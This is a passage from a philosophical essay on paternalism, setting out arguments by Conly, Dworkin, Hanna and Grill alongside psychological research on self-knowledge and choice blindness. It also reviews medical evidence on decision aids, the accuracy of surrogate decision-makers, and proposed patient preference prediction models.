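Even a government that adds no values of its own can impose a ranking on people's values. Most people value both health and pleasure, so a ban on cigarettes assumes which matters more to them. Conly would judge this from evidence, such as how many smokers try to quit. That is reasonable for most smokers, but the ban also binds the smoker who has thought about it and would rather smoke. Gerald Dworkin's review of *Against Autonomy* lists people who rank something above health or survival. They include cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to stay fertile, pregnant women who risk death for a chance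 of a healthy baby, and Justice Jackson, who ignored warnings that he would die sooner so that he could go on working. Dworkin grants that such cases are not typical and that policy should not rest on them alone.

Dworkin's main objection is that Conly misjudges how liberty contributes to a good life. She accepts that people want to be free, among other things, and argues that if liberty is part of happiness, the best way to promote liberty overall may be to curtail it in particular cases. Dworkin prefers to read Mill as holding that directing one's own life is a large part of what makes it worth living. On this reading, a sensible adult's own way of living is the best for him because it is his own.

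Dworkin adds that people can honour a value as well as promote it. An honest person, for example, does not usually lie to stop two others from lying. Conly's measures also mostly promote goods other than liberty, as a ban on large sugary drinks promotes health. Dworkin thinks far fewer of her measures would be justified if a person's liberty could be restricted only to increase that same person's liberty.

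This reply has more force for choices like whom to take as a husband, which are a large part of directing one's life, than for choices like which size of chips to buy. Conly's examples are mostly of the second sort, and Dworkin himself says that people who decide badly should not *always* be free to do so. Her case is therefore quite strong where the choice matters little to the person and the harm is great. It weakens as the choice comes closer to what he values, and the helper then needs better evidence that he is making a mistake by his own standards.

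### Internal and external paternalism

Conly accepts people's ends as they are. A more ambitious helper might think that someone's present ends fall short of his own deeper ones. Whether she is then imposing her values on him depends on the standard she uses to judge him mistaken. In *internal* paternalism, the standard is the person's own judgements under better conditions. It may be his "true self", meaning the commitments he has long held most firmly, or his "ideal self", meaning what he would value if his views were more coherent or he imagined the options more fully. In *external* paternalism, the standard comes from elsewhere, such as society's values or the helper's.

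A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against his refusal, because most people think his religion is mistaken, is an external paternalist. An intern treating Mr R. has a different reason for wanting to override her patient. A fall from a horse has paralysed him from the neck down, and he will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with full capacity to decide, he asks his doctors to disconnect it. But two years earlier he had told his wife that she and their children mattered most to him, and that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. The intern wants to refuse his request because she thinks the trauma has temporarily cut him off from the values he has lived by.

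The justification for interfering also depends on whether the person could come to accept the standard by thinking it over. If Mr R. could do so after some weeks of talking with his family, keeping him on the ventilator in the meantime protects a judgement that he would recognise as his own. If only a non-rational conversion could lead him to accept it, the "true self" has little more authority over him than a stranger would. Interference is easiest to justify when the standard is his own and he could recognise it by deliberating.

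Even so, the evidence about Mr R. is less clear than it seems. He made his earlier statement when he was healthy and could only imagine paralysis, so it is hard to treat it as the more informed view. He is making his present request after a few days of paralysis, with no experience of living that way for years. These are reasons to delay and keep talking, but they do not show which preference is really his. If he still wants to die after he has taken in what has happened and discussed it over an extended period, the doctors should accept that this may be what he values. Anyone who continues to appeal to his true self after that is probably describing their own values.

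### Whether helping someone against their will needs a special excuse

Jason Hanna (2018) denies that there is any distinctive objection to intervening for someone's good. In his opening chapter, *Pro-Paternalism*, he holds that the prospect of advancing some of a person's interests is always a valid reason to intervene in her affairs, and that intervening is justified when, all things considered, it would serve her best interest without wronging anyone else. He excludes interests that would not normally count in favour of an action, such as an interest in sadism.

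In Groll's case of Fatima, her friend Rob hides the car keys to keep her from a concert that may damage her hearing. On Hanna's view, Rob has a good reason to hide them. Whether he should depends on whether her hearing matters more to her interests than the concert, her trust in him and whatever else she would lose.

Hanna defends paternalism largely by arguing that familiar objections to it are really objections to something else. In his review of *In Our Best Interest*, Andrew Cohen gives the example of American drug laws that systematically disadvantage people of colour. This is an argument against discriminatory laws, and it leaves open whether people's own good can justify a drug law. Hanna also doubts that paternalism insults people. Almost nobody now feels insulted by seat belt laws, and a helper can doubt that someone will decide prudently without denying that she is able to run her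 life, as lecturers do when they require adult students to hand in drafts. Hanna adds that laws against injustice also restrict people who might otherwise act badly, and few people find those laws insulting.

The example of the drafts is less persuasive than the others. A lecturer sets the terms of her own course, and students who enrol accept them. She would come closer to paternalism if she went to a former student's house to check that he was working on his novel.

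Hanna has a better argument against the usual compromise, which allows interference only when a choice is not fully voluntary. Joel Feinberg would not force motorcyclists to wear helmets, but he would let the state require a safety course before they decide. Hanna points out that a rider may want to decide without taking the course. If the state may still require it for his own good, then his good can justify restricting an informed wish. Otherwise, requiring the course is as objectionable as requiring the helmet.

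Kalle Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, attacks the underlying principle that respect for a person's liberty makes their own good an invalid reason for interfering with them. An invalid reason has no weight, however strong it would otherwise be. Grill's main case is a woman about to cross a bridge. She is calm, intelligent and well informed about its general condition, and she wants to live. We have studied the bridge more thoroughly and firmly believe that it will collapse. Mill allowed people to stop someone who does not know that a bridge is unsafe, but Grill's walker has most of the facts and has merely miscalculated. Her choice is highly voluntary by Feinberg's standards, so the principle seems to require us to let her cross.

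The principle also draws some odd boundaries. It allows adults to coerce a young teenager for her own good, although she may already have a fair amount of autonomy, but forbids it once she is slightly more competent. A reason that counts fully for one choice can then count for nothing in a nearly identical one.

A more moderate opponent might say that a person's good counts, but at less than full strength. Grill thinks the problem remains. Suppose the reason to respect someone's liberty has a strength of 10, the reason to protect her has a strength of 15, and we count the second at half strength. It then comes to 7.5, so we must leave her to the worse outcome.

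Grill's arguments weaken Groll's view that a person's will can shut out all concern for his good, but they do much less to weaken the case for deferring to people's values. Grill assumes throughout that we should accept people's own views of their good, and the woman on the bridge is in danger of losing what she herself wants. He also sets aside practical considerations such as the risk of error, because he is asking what an ideal legislator should think. A real friend doesn't know that the reason to protect Liam has a strength of 15. If people tend to overestimate how much good they can do for others, a discount could correct for that.

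Cohen's reply to Hanna concerns a person who wants to make her own decisions and live with the results. She does not want to fail, but she would rather live with the freedom to fail than have other people prevent it. Cohen finds this preference reasonable, and so does William Glod, whose work he cites.

Her reply could mean two things, and Hanna has an answer to only one of them. If she means that the freedom to fail is part of what is good for her, he can count it among her interests. It will often outweigh the benefit of interfering, but a large enough benefit could still outweigh it. Or she may mean that other people have no right to weigh her welfare when deciding what to do to her without her consent. Then no benefit to her is large enough, because benefits to her are not supposed to count. Hanna has to reject this claim, and Cohen thinks Hanna sets it aside without answering it.

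The second claim is hard to accept without exceptions, as the bridge case shows. Few people pulled back from a collapsing bridge would complain that their survival was nobody else's business, but Fatima might well complain if Rob hid the keys. A person's claim to decide for herself is much more convincing when she understands what she is deciding. Fatima knows what she risks by going to the concert, while the woman on the bridge does not know that she is about to die.

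### Things that are good whatever a person values

A common argument against interfering with competent adults is that it can't benefit them, because each is the best judge of his own interests. *The right to autonomy and the justification of hard paternalism* (2013) observes that defenders of this "best judge" principle usually rely on a theory that ties a person's good to his preferences. Objective theories of well-being reject that link, so they allow that health, friendship or the use of reason could benefit someone who doesn't care about them.

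Many objective theories appeal to human nature. A plant that loses its leaves to parasites is harmed even though it feels no dissatisfaction. Conly describes the idea that people who fail to develop their central human capacities are harmed in a similar way. Objective theories may also allow comparisons between people. *Health Agency and Perfectionism*, which concerns inequalities in health around the time of birth, defends an objective list partly for this reason. On this view, someone with enough "health agency" is better off, other things being equal, than someone without it. Critics object that a policy based on such a list restricts citizens for their own good and favours one group's idea of the good over another's.

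If a theory of this kind is true, a helper could be right to set aside a person's values even when the person is informed, consistent and content. The other arguments for the helper's judgement don't support doing so in that case.

Conly doubts that any objective theory of what is good for people is true. Some people find fulfilment in solitary study and prayer, as St Jerome did, and choose to do without love. Cruelty is also a distinctively human capacity, so a philosopher who tells people not to develop it must be relying on something other than human nature. James Griffin's list of goods gives no value to sensual pleasure, which many people would put near the top. These objections show that the list is hard to write, but not that nothing belongs on it. It is hard to believe, for example, that constant pain is bad only for people who mind it on reflection.

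A helper with the right list of what is good for everyone still has to apply it. Suppose Liam's mother and sister agree that the list includes love, friendship and control over one's own life. His mother wants to stop his wedding because he will lose his friends over it. His sister wants to help with it because it will give him love. Neither is wrong about the list, but it doesn't specify how much of one good makes up for the loss of another in Liam's life. The obvious way to find out is to look at what he cares about, since he will get little out of a friendship that bores him. His mother's confidence may also come from something unrelated to the list, such as her dislike of his being gay. Having the right list doesn't prevent this, and believing in it may make her less likely to notice.

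These lists usually include some form of control over one's own life, such as practical reason on Martha Nussbaum's list. Anyone who overrides Liam for the sake of an objective good therefore takes away some of another, and has to show that the gain outweighs the loss.

A doctor may sometimes meet all these demands and be right that a patient would be better off with a transfusion, even allowing for his loss of control. Yet Dworkin points out that medicine gives competent patients an absolute right to refuse, although everyone knows that some will be worse off for refusing. He thinks it is unclear how people who judge only by consequences could justify this right. They might say that doctors would misuse a power to override refusals, but this would not explain why a patient has a legitimate complaint against a doctor who used it well. His complaint is easier to explain if the decision was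 his to make.

An objective theorist can accept this. Foot, Richard Kraut and Nussbaum all defend objective accounts of the good life, and Conly notes that none of them supports coercing people into living it. Nussbaum wants governments to make certain goods easier to obtain and let people choose whether to take them up. An aunt who believes friendship is good for everyone could likewise pay for Liam to spend a weekend with his old friends, even if he has lately said he no longer cares about them. He can turn the offer down, and if he goes, he may find that he still cares about them.

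## How well people know their own values

If Liam says he no longer cares about his old friends, and his aunt pays for him to spend a weekend with them anyway, she is acting on a guess that he is wrong about himself. The argument from self-knowledge depends on such mistakes being uncommon. Psychologists have tested people's self-knowledge for half a century, and people have done badly on some of the tests. But most of the experiments test whether people know why they chose something, how they will feel later, or what they think at that moment. The presumption in favour of Liam's values depends on whether he knows what he cares about from one year to the next, which far fewer studies have examined.

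### Explaining one's own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiment, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had made any difference.

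Another of their studies had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the pairs doubled how often students gave the expected answer (here, Tide), from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

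People also give credit to things that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who read the passage said it made the scene more powerful. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices much as a stranger would, by thinking of a plausible cause.

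They acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The stockings also did not differ in quality, so the shoppers had nothing to care about in choosing between them, and anyone who gave a reason had to make one up.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have mistaken the causes of a decision for the decision process itself. A shopper who doesn't notice that an item's position influenced her choice may still be able to report accurately how she decided. The distinction matters even more for values. Suppose Liam says he fell for his fiancé because of the man's jokes, when the main reason was that they met at the end of a lonely winter. Liam is wrong about why he fell in love, but he may still love his fiancé. Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people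 know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do.

An older experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell suggests that people may not notice when their opinions change. Students wrote essays against their own views, under conditions that usually lead people to change their minds. Their opinions did change, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one. Students in a comparison group remembered accurately. This is a worry for a helper, because someone who says "I've always wanted to get married" is partly describing his past, and he may have unknowingly revised his memory of it to fit what he wants now. He can't check this by introspection, but a friend who remembers what he said about marriage at twenty-five can.

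### Knowing how much each thing mattered

Shoppers don't intend a stocking's position to influence them, but people might know much more about the considerations they deliberately weigh. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five studies with 1,144 Americans. Some participants made a hundred choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Others chose between real films and afterwards had to watch the trailer for one they had picked. Participants then reported how much each feature had counted in their choices. The researchers used computer models to infer from the choices how much each feature had actually counted, and compared the results with the participants' reports.

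People's reports of how much weight they gave each feature were surprisingly accurate. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving out everyone in the three studies who had done so lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate in describing how they had combined the features into a decision. Between 35 and 47 per cent got this completely right, compared with about one in six expected from guessing.

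If Nisbett and Wilson were right about these choices, an outsider who saw the same evidence should do equally well. So Morris and colleagues showed each of several hundred observers one person's choices, asked them to work out what had mattered to that person, and paid them for accuracy. The choosers' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the actual weights as the observers' answers did for homes, and five times as much for films. Observers who were demographically similar to the chooser did no better than the others. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average they predicted a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

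This is the best evidence that people know something about their own priorities that others cannot simply infer from their behaviour. But the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, which people seldom do in ordinary life. The observers were also strangers who saw a list of choices, whereas Liam's friend has known him for years. Other studies, using various methods, have generally found weaker links between the weights people state and those their choices reveal. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a 2024 study of how parents choose schools, puts the typical range at 0.40 to 0.70.

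Individuals' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured explained why, including people's ratings of their own self-reflection and insight. Someone's claim to know themselves very well is therefore weak evidence that they do.

### Answers that people fail to recognise as reversed

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues used a magician's trick to test whether people notice when they get something they did not choose. In their first experiment, described in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants looked at two photographs of women, chose the more attractive face, and then explained their choice with the photograph in hand. In three of fifteen rounds, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. People failed to notice 87 per cent of the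 swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness and have since found it in several other areas. The same paper, which studied adolescents and children, found that it did not depend on how personally relevant the choice was.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9 on a clipboard survey. Half of them rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare before their privacy. The rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email, Israel's conflict with Hamas, and sheltering immigrants whom the state had ordered to leave. A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants turned back to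 that page to discuss their answers, the slip had stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should forbid email surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should permit it.

Each person discussed two reversed answers, and 69 per cent accepted at least one of them. Fifty-three per cent of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once, in the unanimous judgement of three raters who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers the experimenters had reversed.

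Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude from these results that people have no real moral opinions, since that would mean that half of Sweden had no views on the most prominent moral questions of the day. They suggest that the results may reveal an openness to change that is otherwise hard to see. A more ordinary explanation for part of the effect is that people know they sometimes misread forms and tick the wrong box. Those who corrected a reversed answer usually assumed they had done this. Some of the others may have trusted the form more than their memory, and then done their best to defend the answer on it.

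The more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to correct a reversed answer, although they still missed about a third of the reversals of their most extreme ratings. Politically active people were better at spotting changes to their answers on current issues than on abstract principles. But people who said that they held strong moral views in general did no better than anyone else. Involvement with a particular question seems to help people notice a changed answer more than a general sense of conviction does. Hall and colleagues did not ask about anything that participants had built their lives around. Liam would presumably notice if a form showed him agreeing that teaching music is a waste of time.

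So choice blindness mainly shows how unstable momentary attitudes can be, especially on questions that haven't affected people's lives. It should also make helpers wary of treating fluent reasons as evidence of an existing preference. If Liam gives three good reasons for wanting a large wedding, this doesn't show that he wanted one before his friend asked. Helpers can also create a preference while trying to discover it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that people sometimes come to like an option they rejected but received anyway. If a friend tells Liam "you said you wanted a big wedding", when he said something vaguer, he may come to want one.

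### Future feelings and present ones

Timothy Wilson went on to study, with Daniel Gilbert, how well people predict their own emotions, which psychologists call affective forecasting. They found that people usually know whether an event will please or upset them but overestimate how strongly and for how long. In one study, assistant professors expected that failing to get tenure would make them less happy for years, but academics who had been denied tenure were about as happy as those who had received it. The comparison is imperfect because the people making predictions and the people living with the outcome were different. Linda Levine and her colleagues argued that some of the error arises because people predict how they will feel about an event but are later asked how they feel in general. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this and maintained that the bias is real.

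Even if Wilson and Gilbert are right that people mispredict their future happiness, a person can make that mistake and still know what he cares about. An academic who recovers from losing her post may still value scholarship as much as ever. If Liam says he could never be happy single, his friend has good reason to doubt the prediction, but not yet to doubt that he values marriage. But if he values marriage only because he expects to be miserable without it, correcting the prediction may change what he values. His friend can tell him about people who expected the same and were fine, and see whether it makes a difference to him.

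In 2008 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel made a broader case against introspection, arguing that people are often badly wrong even about their current conscious experience. A man may sincerely deny that he is angry while his wife can see it in his face. Many people believe they see most of the scene in front of them clearly, until they try to identify a playing card held off to one side. If Schwitzgebel is right, a friend can reasonably doubt Liam's claim that he feels nothing when his fiancé shouts at him.

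People are less prone to this kind of error about their lasting values, because knowing them doesn't depend on reading one feeling correctly. Liam can remember hundreds of lessons, what he did on his free evenings, and which invitations he was glad to turn down. If he misjudges his mood on some of those occasions, the mistakes may largely cancel out, unless they all go in the same direction. Someone who regularly mistakes dread for excitement will end up with a wrong idea of what he cares about, however many occasions he remembers. Deliberating in Moran's way would not correct the mistake, since his feelings might not follow his judgement.

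### Values over the years, and as others see them

Psychologists usually measure values by questionnaire. *On being better than average in values*, a 2026 study of 227 students at an Israeli university, used a common one, the Schwartz Value Survey. Participants rate how important each of 44 items is as a guiding principle in their life, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). These questions are much closer to what a helper wants to know than questions about stockings or photographs. They also make it easy for people to flatter themselves, because anyone can claim honesty as a guiding principle.

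When adults retake Schwartz's questionnaires after several years, researchers generally find that their values are quite stable. Someone who cared about tradition more than most people did the first time usually still does, although priorities shift somewhat, particularly in early adulthood and after upheavals such as migration. So people do not simply invent their values each time a researcher asks. But consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, a man who has told himself since boyhood that money means nothing to him could be mistaken and still give the same answer at thirty and at fifty.

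One way to check how well people know their own values is to compare their ratings of those values with ratings by people who know them. Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014) did this in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*. The median correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.47 for four broad groups of values and 0.50 for six that were specific to the culture studied. For the main personality traits, such as extraversion, it was 0.51. The similarity is striking, because one might expect other people to see how talkative someone is much more easily than what that person cares about.

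A correlation of 0.5 means that the two sets of ratings share only about a quarter of their variation. Some of the disagreement must be noise in the questionnaires. The rest could come from friends who do not know the person well enough or from people who do not see themselves clearly, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which. Agreement does not prove accuracy either. Liam's friend may rate him as devoted to family life because he has often told her that he is, in which case her rating is not independent evidence.

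Still, the level of agreement between people's reports of their own values and their friends' reports counts against two extreme views. If people mostly invented the values they report, their friends would probably agree with them less, since friends also see how they behave. Friends would also agree with them less if people knew their own values as much better than everyone else as Mill claimed. The results are roughly what we would expect if valuing is a pattern of feeling and conduct that the person sees most of and others see in part. Surrogates have a harder task, because they must predict what someone would choose in a particular medical emergency.

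### Helping people to work out what they value

Studies of patient decision aids test what happens when people get help thinking about their values before they choose. A decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that explains the benefits and harms of each option and prompts patients to consider which of these matter most to them. A woman with early breast cancer, for example, might consider how much she minds losing the breast compared with having radiotherapy.

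Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, reviewed 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions. Patients who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely as those who had usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). This estimate comes from 21 of the trials, and the reviewers are only moderately confident of it. Cochrane's summary of the review for general readers, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, explains that few trials measured this outcome. Patients who used an aid also scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge of their options and were clearer about what mattered to them, but they did not regret their decisions any less.

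A ratio of 1.75 may overstate the benefit. *Clarifying Values*, a 2021 meta-analysis, looked more narrowly at exercises designed to help people work out their values. In the 11 of its 43 trials that counted how many people chose against what they had said mattered to them, the exercises reduced that number by about 4 in every 100 people. The difference is probably partly because Stacey and colleagues counted choices that were both informed and in line with the patient's values, so some of the gain they found will have come from patients learning the facts. Some patients also have little room to improve. In one trial reviewed in *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making*, 94.2 per cent of those with an aid chose in line with their values, compared with 92.7 per cent of those without one.

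*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of an exercise that infers what matters to patients from a series of trade-offs. The exercise brought patients' choices closer to their values but did not make them feel clearer about those values. As with the insight questionnaires that Morris and colleagues used, this suggests that feeling clear about one's values is a poor guide to whether one is acting on them.

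These trials all compare a patient's choice with the values the patient states, so they cannot detect misstated values. They do show that a choice made without help is weaker evidence of what a patient cares about than it appears, because the patient may not have known the facts or thought about which of them mattered to him. They also show that a helper can address this as the designers of the aids did, by supplying the facts and putting the question clearly, without trying to guess or correct the patient's values.

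### Considered statements and offhand preferences

None of the experiments described here directly compares considered statements of values with offhand preferences, but together they suggest how much the two differ. Suppose Liam says over a drink that he would hate a big wedding. He may have said it because his sister had just been complaining about hers. He may be able to explain the remark fluently even if he didn't hold the view five minutes earlier, and if his friend misremembers it next week and says he wanted a big wedding, he might well defend that view instead. The remark alone would be a poor reason for her to cancel a marquee.

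Suppose he has told her several times over two years, in private and in different moods, that he wants to grow old with someone. He has thought about what he would give up for it, and he turned down a job abroad partly for that reason. An error caused by the wording of a question or the mood of an evening is unlikely to recur on so many occasions. He has also weighed this goal against others he cares about, and participants in Morris's studies did well at a similar task. His friend has seen some of the same pattern, so she can tell him if it looks different to her. The remaining errors are persistent ones, such as a flattering picture of himself that he has held for years, or memories that he has changed to suit the present.

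Liam's considered statement is therefore fairly reliable, and much more reliable than the remark about the wedding. It also deserves more trust than his account of why he wants to marry or his prediction of how miserable he would be if he didn't. He has a large advantage over an official or a stranger in judging what he values, and a real but modest one over a friend of twenty years. Nothing in the research on values supports Mill's word "immeasurably". Even the modest advantage is enough reason for his friend to start from what he says.

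If she suspects he was speaking offhand, she can ask him again a few weeks later and put the question the other way round.

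## How well others judge what matters to a person

Someone who often misjudges their own life may still do better without interference, because other people might misjudge it more often. In *On Liberty*, Mill writes that the strongest argument against the public interfering in purely personal conduct is that, when it does, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place."

Mill thinks a majority judges fairly well what people owe one another, because its members only have to know how a kind of behaviour would affect them. When they judge how somebody else should live, they have at best an opinion about what is good for him, and often they consult only their own likes and dislikes. Mill's examples include the Puritans, who tried to put down music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had enough power. He adds that even a well-meaning public has to rely on general presumptions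 about people, some of which are false, and that the true ones may not fit the individual.

### How often a helper can afford to be wrong

Mill's argument doesn't require people to be good judges of their own lives. Suppose Liam has two options, one of which is better by his own standards. A friend who overrides him takes the option he rejected, so one of them is right and the other is wrong. The argument depends on how often she is right when they disagree, which can be less than half the time even if she is right about most choices. Suppose Liam chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time, his friend would choose correctly for him 68 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then disagree on about 39 of every 100 choices, and Liam will be right on about 26 of those.

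Some mistakes do more harm than others, so how often a friend is right is not all that matters. A friend who is wrong in two disagreements out of three still does more good than harm if each success does more than twice as much good as each failure does harm. If she stops Liam from putting his savings into a cousin's restaurant, she may lose him a modest profit or save his home. She also has to count his resentment as a harm, even when she is right.

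Mill's examples do not show how often friends go wrong. He was writing about majorities that make laws for strangers, and he makes an exception for strong personal attachments when he says that other people take only a trifling interest in a man's well-being. Medicine provides better evidence, because relatives and doctors often have to judge what matters to a patient and researchers can compare their judgements with the patient's own.

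### Relatives predicting treatment choices

A surrogate, often a close relative, is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. An unconscious patient can't confirm that the surrogate got it right, so researchers use hypothetical cases. They ask a patient who can still make decisions whether he would want, for example, a breathing machine if a major stroke left him in a coma. Separately, they ask his surrogate to predict his answer.

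In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* More than nine in ten of the scenarios involved treatment that the patient would need to stay alive. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 63 to 72). They were more accurate when the scenario concerned the patient's current health (79 per cent) than when it concerned dementia (58 per cent).

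Later work has found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies that included scenarios of cognitive impairment, gives a median agreement of 71 per cent. The middle half of the results fell between 64 and 75 per cent, and the full range was 33 to 100. Some of these studies date from the 1990s, so the two reviews probably include some of the same ones. Agreement was lower on a harder test. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35 per cent of pairs of patients and surrogates agreed on the goals of care at the end of life. Sixty per cent of the surrogates were unsure how the patient would feel about continuing life-sustaining treatment.

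Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates were not significantly more accurate when the patient had picked them or had talked to them about treatment preferences. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, reports earlier evidence that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know, which helps little if they then guess wrong.

Two small studies in the dementia review are more encouraging. In one, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand were considerably more accurate. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss his values with a researcher. The first result may only mean that couples who talk about death are closer in other ways. The second is more interesting because a relative who listens to someone else's questions may learn things she would never have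 thought to ask about. She could infer very little about his views on feeding tubes from a remark about not wanting to be a burden.

The surrogates were all predicting a patient's answers without being able to ask the patient at the time. Liam's friend is in a much better position, since Liam is awake and she can ask him. The surrogates' error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often she would be wrong after a proper conversation, though a better one of how often she would be wrong if she skipped it because she had known him for twenty years.

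### Chance, the majority and changes of mind

Surrogates' pooled accuracy of 68 per cent is clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance at predicting patients' preferences. That claim is too strong for the pooled figure but close to the truth about dementia.

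A coin is a very weak competitor, however. If nine patients in ten want a certain treatment, someone who has never met any of them can be right nine times in ten by always answering yes. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study in which 200 pairs considered four hypothetical choices after a stroke. The surrogates agreed with the patients 76.5 per cent of the time overall, which sounds respectable. For three of the choices, the study's figures show how someone who always gave the commoner answer would have done:

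| Choice | Surrogates' agreement with patients | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard clinical trial or taking the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

The surrogates did slightly worse each time. The researchers also calculated kappa, which measures how much two people agree beyond chance, given how often each says yes. It is 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. The surrogates' kappa was 0.18 for the first choice and −0.02 for the fourth, which was between the drug and a trial with a more flexible design.

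Doctors still have reason to consult relatives rather than give everyone the usual treatment. In the first scenario, 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug and five did not. Someone who always answered yes would have scored better than the surrogates but got all five wrong, while the surrogates identified one of them. Mill's worry about general presumptions applies to these five patients. They most need somebody who knows them, because everyone else will get what they want by default. A helper's overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well she serves a person with unusual values.

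Surrogates' accuracy should also be judged against how consistent patients are themselves, because people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, who found that most patients' preferences about the end of life stayed stable over time and as their health changed. About 30 per cent of patients changed theirs in ways that were hard to predict. Even a wife who knew exactly what her husband wanted last spring could be wrong about what he wants now, so no relative could be right every time. Some of what the studies count as surrogates' error is therefore patients changing their minds. The 30 per cent is a share of patients, not of answers, so one can't subtract it from 100 and compare the result with the surrogates' 68 per cent accuracy.

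### Predicting preferences from data

The most common answer can predict a patient's choice better than a relative can, so a statistical model that also uses information about the patient might do better still. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a model in 2014, called the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, health, attitudes and values, and about what treatment they would want in various situations. When a patient could not decide, the model would use the answers of people with similar characteristics to estimate what he would most likely choose.

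Critics object that this tells a doctor about people like the patient, not about him. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes adapting a large language model to the patient's own digital records, such as things he had written, and using it to simulate what he would say about treatment.

Enthusiasm for these tools has run ahead of the evidence for them. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) notes that algorithms which predict preferences had not yet been used in patients' medical decisions. It suggests that they may be a better guide than estranged relatives, friends and court-appointed surrogates, but a wife of thirty years would be much harder to outperform. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* is sympathetic to the idea but concedes that research has not yet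 shown whether such a model would be more or less accurate than a surrogate.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that the personalised version faces a dilemma. If the patient's records contain real evidence of what he would want, the family and doctors can read it themselves, in context, without a model to paraphrase it. If the records contain none, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but at best it will reflect what people in general prefer.

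The second half of this argument is convincing, because a fluent guess is worse than an admission of ignorance when a life depends on the answer. The first half is less convincing. A man may have written ten thousand messages without ever mentioning ventilators, but many of them may bear on how he feels about depending on other people. No family could read them all in the two days before a decision. A model might find the relevant ones, though it would then be more useful for showing them to his relatives than for answering on his behalf.

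A fair test of the model would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask patients who still have capacity what they would want, and ask again some weeks later. They could then compare the first answer with the model's prediction, a relative's prediction, the most common answer in the population, and the patient's second answer. If the model was more accurate than the relatives but not the most common answer, the test would show only that relatives are poor at guessing what most people want. If it was more accurate than both, its predictions would reflect something about the individual patient. Its accuracy for the minority who want something unusual would also matter, since a model built on averages is most likely to fail them.

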